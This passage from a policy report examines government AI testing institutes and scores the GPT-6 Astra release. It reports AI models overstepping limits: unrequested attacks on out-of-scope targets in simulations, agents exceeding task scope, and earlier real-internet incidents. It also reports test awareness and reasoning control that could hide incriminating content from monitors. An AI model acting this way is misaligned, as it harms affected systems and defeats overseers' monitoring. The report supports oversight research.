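The number of faults still open is harder to handle. Customers would want to know it, but publishing it on release day could encourage attackers to look for the faults. The institute could give cleared auditors the number immediately and publish it later, after the developer has had time to respond. It should publish on the same schedule for every model. Otherwise, readers would reasonably suspect that a missing notice meant bad news.

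### Money and staff

Testers' capacity to follow up findings depends on their own resources. If the $10 million a year for CAISI, the American centre, is an eighth of AISI's budget, AISI has roughly $80 million. Transformer counted about $15 million for CAISI in 2026, because it included half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. It put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, or slightly under $90 million, and its staff at more than three times CAISI's.

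These figures are close enough to show that the difference is large however one counts. An institute short of staff can easily neglect retesting, because testing a new model is usually more urgent than checking a fix to an old one. If an institute retests a smaller share of fixes while running more tests, it may have too few staff for the work.

The quality of testing doesn't depend only on money. Transformer reported in July that CAISI was widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who previously led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. But a few excellent researchers can't examine several frontier models at once.

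In the summer of 2026 members of the House of Representatives were working on the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its responsibilities into law. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. More funding would not by itself require anyone to act on the centre's findings.

The centre has also changed directors repeatedly. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, Fall was the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. The centre was still without a permanent director in early November.

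Frequent changes in leadership can interrupt work that lasts longer than one test, such as negotiating better access or pressing a company for an overdue fix. Burns's removal may also discourage qualified candidates, because some officials attributed it to the administration's feud with Anthropic, and many people with the right experience have worked for one of the few leading developers. Having former employees test a company's models raises a legitimate concern about conflicts of interest, but the institute could address it by keeping them out of decisions about that company.

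### Closer to the White House

The two former officials are the source for the news that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press did not name the office, and the White House did not answer its specific questions about the centre.

Supporters of closer ties argue that they could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI's tests apparently had little influence on the suspension of Fable, which gives this argument some support. A testing centre that reports directly to the people making such decisions is more likely to influence them.

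AISI also has close links to political leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been a chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Transformer suggested that AISI has more influence across government than CAISI does. An institute can therefore be close to political leaders and still do useful testing.

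Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could do the work. Toh warned that treating model safety as a national security issue encourages secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testers still have when the largest developers are setting up their own evaluations and hiring outside evaluators.

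CAISI was not fully independent before this change either. White House officials stopped its publications in June, when it still formally answered only to the Commerce Department. The new arrangement could make interference easier to hide, because an informal request may leave no written record.

Officials could reduce this risk and still let the centre advise the White House. They could put the reporting line in writing, keep the testers' original report, and record who requested each later change and why. An inspector general, the official who investigates a department from within, could then compare the original with the version that reached the president's advisers. If the only changes removed attack details, the critics' fears would look exaggerated. The inspector general would have direct evidence of interference if someone had changed a finding from "serious" to "minor" without a new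 test.

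## The measures applied to one release: GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a useful release to try the measures on because two governments apparently tested it and OpenAI published a long account of its safety. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026. A limited set of organisations received the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

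Most of what outsiders know about the official tests comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes a summary of AISI's results. AISI published its own report on 28 September. Its director, Henry de Zoete, also mentioned the testing in a letter to Parliament, which ITPro quoted. The only statement on the American side came from Sam Altman, who said that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", CBS News reported.

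In the scorecard, "documented" means both OpenAI and a government body publicly support the entry. "One party" means only one of them does.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Status | Source | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, UK | AISI tested it before release | Documented | OpenAI; de Zoete's letter in ITPro | Not before launch |
| Coverage, US | OpenAI submitted it for review | One party | Altman in CBS News | Reportedly tested |
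| Lead time | Number of days not public | Unknown | None | None for AISI |
| Working window | "Limited" for AISI, with some tests unfinished | One party | OpenAI | None for AISI |
| Checkpoint match | AISI had a pre-release version of unknown similarity | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Assets | AISI had the raw written reasoning, and a version with cyber classifiers off | One party for each asset | OpenAI; The Next Web | Unknown |
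| Terms | Conditions for this test not public | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Response to findings | No published response to AISI's findings | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Publication | Summary on release day, AISI's report 25 days later | Documented | OpenAI; AISI | None known |

The entries for Mythos 5.1 rest on press reports and on de Zoete's letter.

### What the entries rest on

Coverage is the only measure known for the American review of Astra. CBS News mentioned Altman's remark in a story about the framework under EO 14409, but CAISI has its own agreement with OpenAI and could also have taken part. OpenAI's system card includes results from AISI and several private testers, but none from an American agency.

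AISI almost certainly tested Astra before any customer had it, which means its lead time was more than zero. De Zoete's statement is not enough on its own to show this, because he wrote only that AISI had tested Astra before its release to the public, which came after the release to the first organisations. But OpenAI included AISI's results in the system card of 3 September, and its log of later changes to the card does not list them as an addition.

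AISI ran out of time to finish testing how well monitors can catch Astra misbehaving while it works as an agent. OpenAI didn't publish how many days AISI had, but it did report that Apollo Research had three, two of them with fast access and visible reasoning. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the test was so short.

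OpenAI described the version of Astra that Apollo tested as "near-final" and representative, but did not say the same of the version AISI tested. The product has also changed since. On 29 September OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own computers in the cloud. In one of OpenAI's tests, dots exceeded the scope of a task, with moderate consequences, in 8.6% of runs with five other tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI published no results from government tests of dots, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna.

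The conditions of AISI's test are not public, and they may have changed just before Astra's release. In August, after AISI and the private security firm Irregular reported that models had gone beyond the limits of their tests, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing and focus on higher-risk evaluations, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. Nobody has said publicly whether this affected AISI's access to Astra.

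### What AISI found

AISI's main new test measured whether Astra stays within the limits of its task. In July, agents that AISI was testing had taken unsanctioned actions on the real internet. OpenAI reported that AISI had switched on live internet access for that exercise without explicitly telling the agents how they could use it, and that AISI thinks this may have contributed to their actions.

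The new test was a full simulation in which other language models produced the response to everything Astra did, so Astra could not reach a real network or system. Astra received a difficult cybersecurity task that earlier attempts had failed to complete, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests, were switched off.

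Astra carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside the task, in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's account of the 28 September report. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, was 6.3%. These rates are for the model without one of its main protections, so they don't measure how often customers would see such an attack.

OpenAI's summary of AISI's work gives different numbers. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. The gap between 12% and the 29.2% in AISI's later report is too large to be chance, so AISI probably changed the test or counted differently. The fall from 12% to 0.4% is more useful to anyone who runs agents, because clearer instructions take little effort to write. It also supports AISI's suspicion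 that vague instructions contributed to the July incident.

The comparison between Astra and Sol needs caution for two reasons. A more capable model can complete an attack that a weaker one would attempt and fail, so the higher rate may partly reflect skill. Astra also often considered in its written reasoning that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it knows that the target is fake, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. It noted that in earlier incidents models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do, so a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated offers little protection to real systems.

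AISI found that in its simulations Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models, but OpenAI's tests suggested the opposite. In one test, OpenAI added forbidden targets to some very hard hacking tasks. Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

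Both results can be correct, since the tests presented different temptations. But someone who had seen only OpenAI's result might have thought the problem was nearly solved. On 9 September OpenAI updated the card to caution that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It did not say whether AISI's work had prompted the change.

AISI also examined how easily people could monitor Astra by reading its written reasoning, and its results were mostly worrying:

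- Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. A model with this much control could more easily leave out something incriminating.
- Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the competition maths problems at a difficulty AISI rated at 30.9 minutes. Sol's figure was 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.
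- In long simulated cyber runs, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning that users can see were missing. AISI had intended to use such summaries for monitoring its own cyber tests.

AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors. In a separate test, it found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being prompted.

### Why OpenAI limited Astra's cyber functions

Ordinary users can't use most of Astra's hacking ability, because the model refuses many requests and monitors block others. Only people OpenAI has vetted through its Daybreak programme can use more of that ability. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for code that proves a software flaw is exploitable, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders.

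OpenAI attributes these limits to its own evaluations. On 7 August, 27 days before the release, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Critical is the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The framework requires safeguards for such a model even when only OpenAI's staff use it.

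OpenAI later confirmed the rating. Astra scored 100% on a test that uses known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training. It therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts then gave it a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised without offering ideas. Astra built a working attack on each. It took 29 hours to build one for a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to build one for the official version.

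Irregular's results were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that neither model solved a challenge in the hardest category. The Critical rating therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's in-house work. A government test of the same abilities would have been valuable, but the AISI results that OpenAI published with the model are about its behaviour and how easily people can monitor it.

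OpenAI does not credit any government finding for the limits in the system card or its shorter *Safety overview* (2026). It says its internal use of Astra shaped the new system that monitors customers' agents for unauthorised actions. AISI's main result would have been another good reason to build that system, but OpenAI does not cite it.

The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI's own tests led to the limits, with a private tester adding evidence, though this relies on OpenAI's account. The order of events makes it unlikely that governments were the main cause, since company policy already required strong safeguards once OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. But officials may have influenced details such as who received Astra first. The American findings are secret, as is the full internal report on safeguards that OpenAI's leaders used when they approved the launch.

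### Which purposes the testing served

The tests clearly informed the British government. Before any customers had Astra, AISI knew that the model would sometimes attack targets outside its task and that its reasoning had become less reliable for supervising it. The US government may have learned as much or more. Altman's word "productive" is weak evidence for this, because a company might use it whether a review found serious faults or found nothing and ended quickly.

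It is uncertain whether the tests helped OpenAI fix anything. The missing reasoning summaries would be easy to check, because the fault is specific and a tester could measure it again in a day. AISI warned that the problem could undermine monitoring if it continued after release. OpenAI published the warning but did not report a fix, a retest or a reason for leaving the fault alone. It may have fixed the fault without saying so.

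Outsiders cannot judge whether official findings affected the decision to release Astra. OpenAI said it was confident in the launch because its alignment tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. AISI's simulation is evidence against that claim in at least one setting, and OpenAI had AISI's results when it released the model. OpenAI may have weighed those results and reasonably judged them less important than its other evidence, or it may have received them after it had already decided. Knowing when AISI delivered its findings would help to distinguish these explanations.

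The public gained something from the British tests. OpenAI published unfavourable results from a government body on release day, and AISI followed with a report whose main finding conflicts with the company's general message. Customers could take both into account, but the American review gave them no findings.

### Missing facts that governments could publish

Five missing facts would fill most of the gaps in the scorecard:

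- the first and last day of each government's access;
- the version each government tested, and whether OpenAI released it unchanged;
- the American agencies that took part;
- the day on which OpenAI received each set of findings;
- the number of serious faults that OpenAI has fixed and testers have retested.

None of these would help an attacker. OpenAI published the length of Apollo's access in the same document where it described AISI's only as "limited", so disclosing the number of days is very unlikely to be dangerous.

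It is harder to decide whether officials should disclose if Astra counts as a covered frontier model under EO 14409. Confirming it for Astra alone would reveal little, since OpenAI has publicly given the model its highest cyber rating. But if officials published the answer for every model, outsiders could compare the list with public test scores and estimate where the classified threshold lies. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the list, but it doesn't apply to the dates of a review.

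### Why the entries should not become a single score

One could score Astra by giving one point for each of its two documented entries, half a point for each of its three entries from one party, and nothing for its four unknown entries. That gives 3.5 points out of 9, or 39%. Leaving out the unknown entries gives 3.5 out of 5, or 70%. The first method counts secrecy as failure even if the testing was excellent, while the second lets a government raise its score by withholding a bad result. Both measure how much the public knows about the testing rather than how good it was.

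Scoring the quality of each entry would not solve the problem, because a high score on one measure can't always make up for a low score on another. If testers got the model the day after release, but received every asset they wanted, had two months and published everything, the agreement could still get full marks on eight of the nine rows. Its total would be 89%, even though no testing took place before release.

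How much each row matters also depends on the purpose. A cybersecurity agency preparing its defences needs a long lead time and may not care about publication. A hospital choosing a model cares a great deal about publication and hardly at all about the length of the government's head start. Any fixed set of weights would favour one of them.

A policymaker can instead list the facts needed for each purpose and check whether they are all available. Judging whether testing informed the decision to release Astra requires the date of the findings, the date of the decision and OpenAI's written response. All three are missing, so the correct entry for that purpose is "cannot judge", even if the rest of the scorecard is complete.
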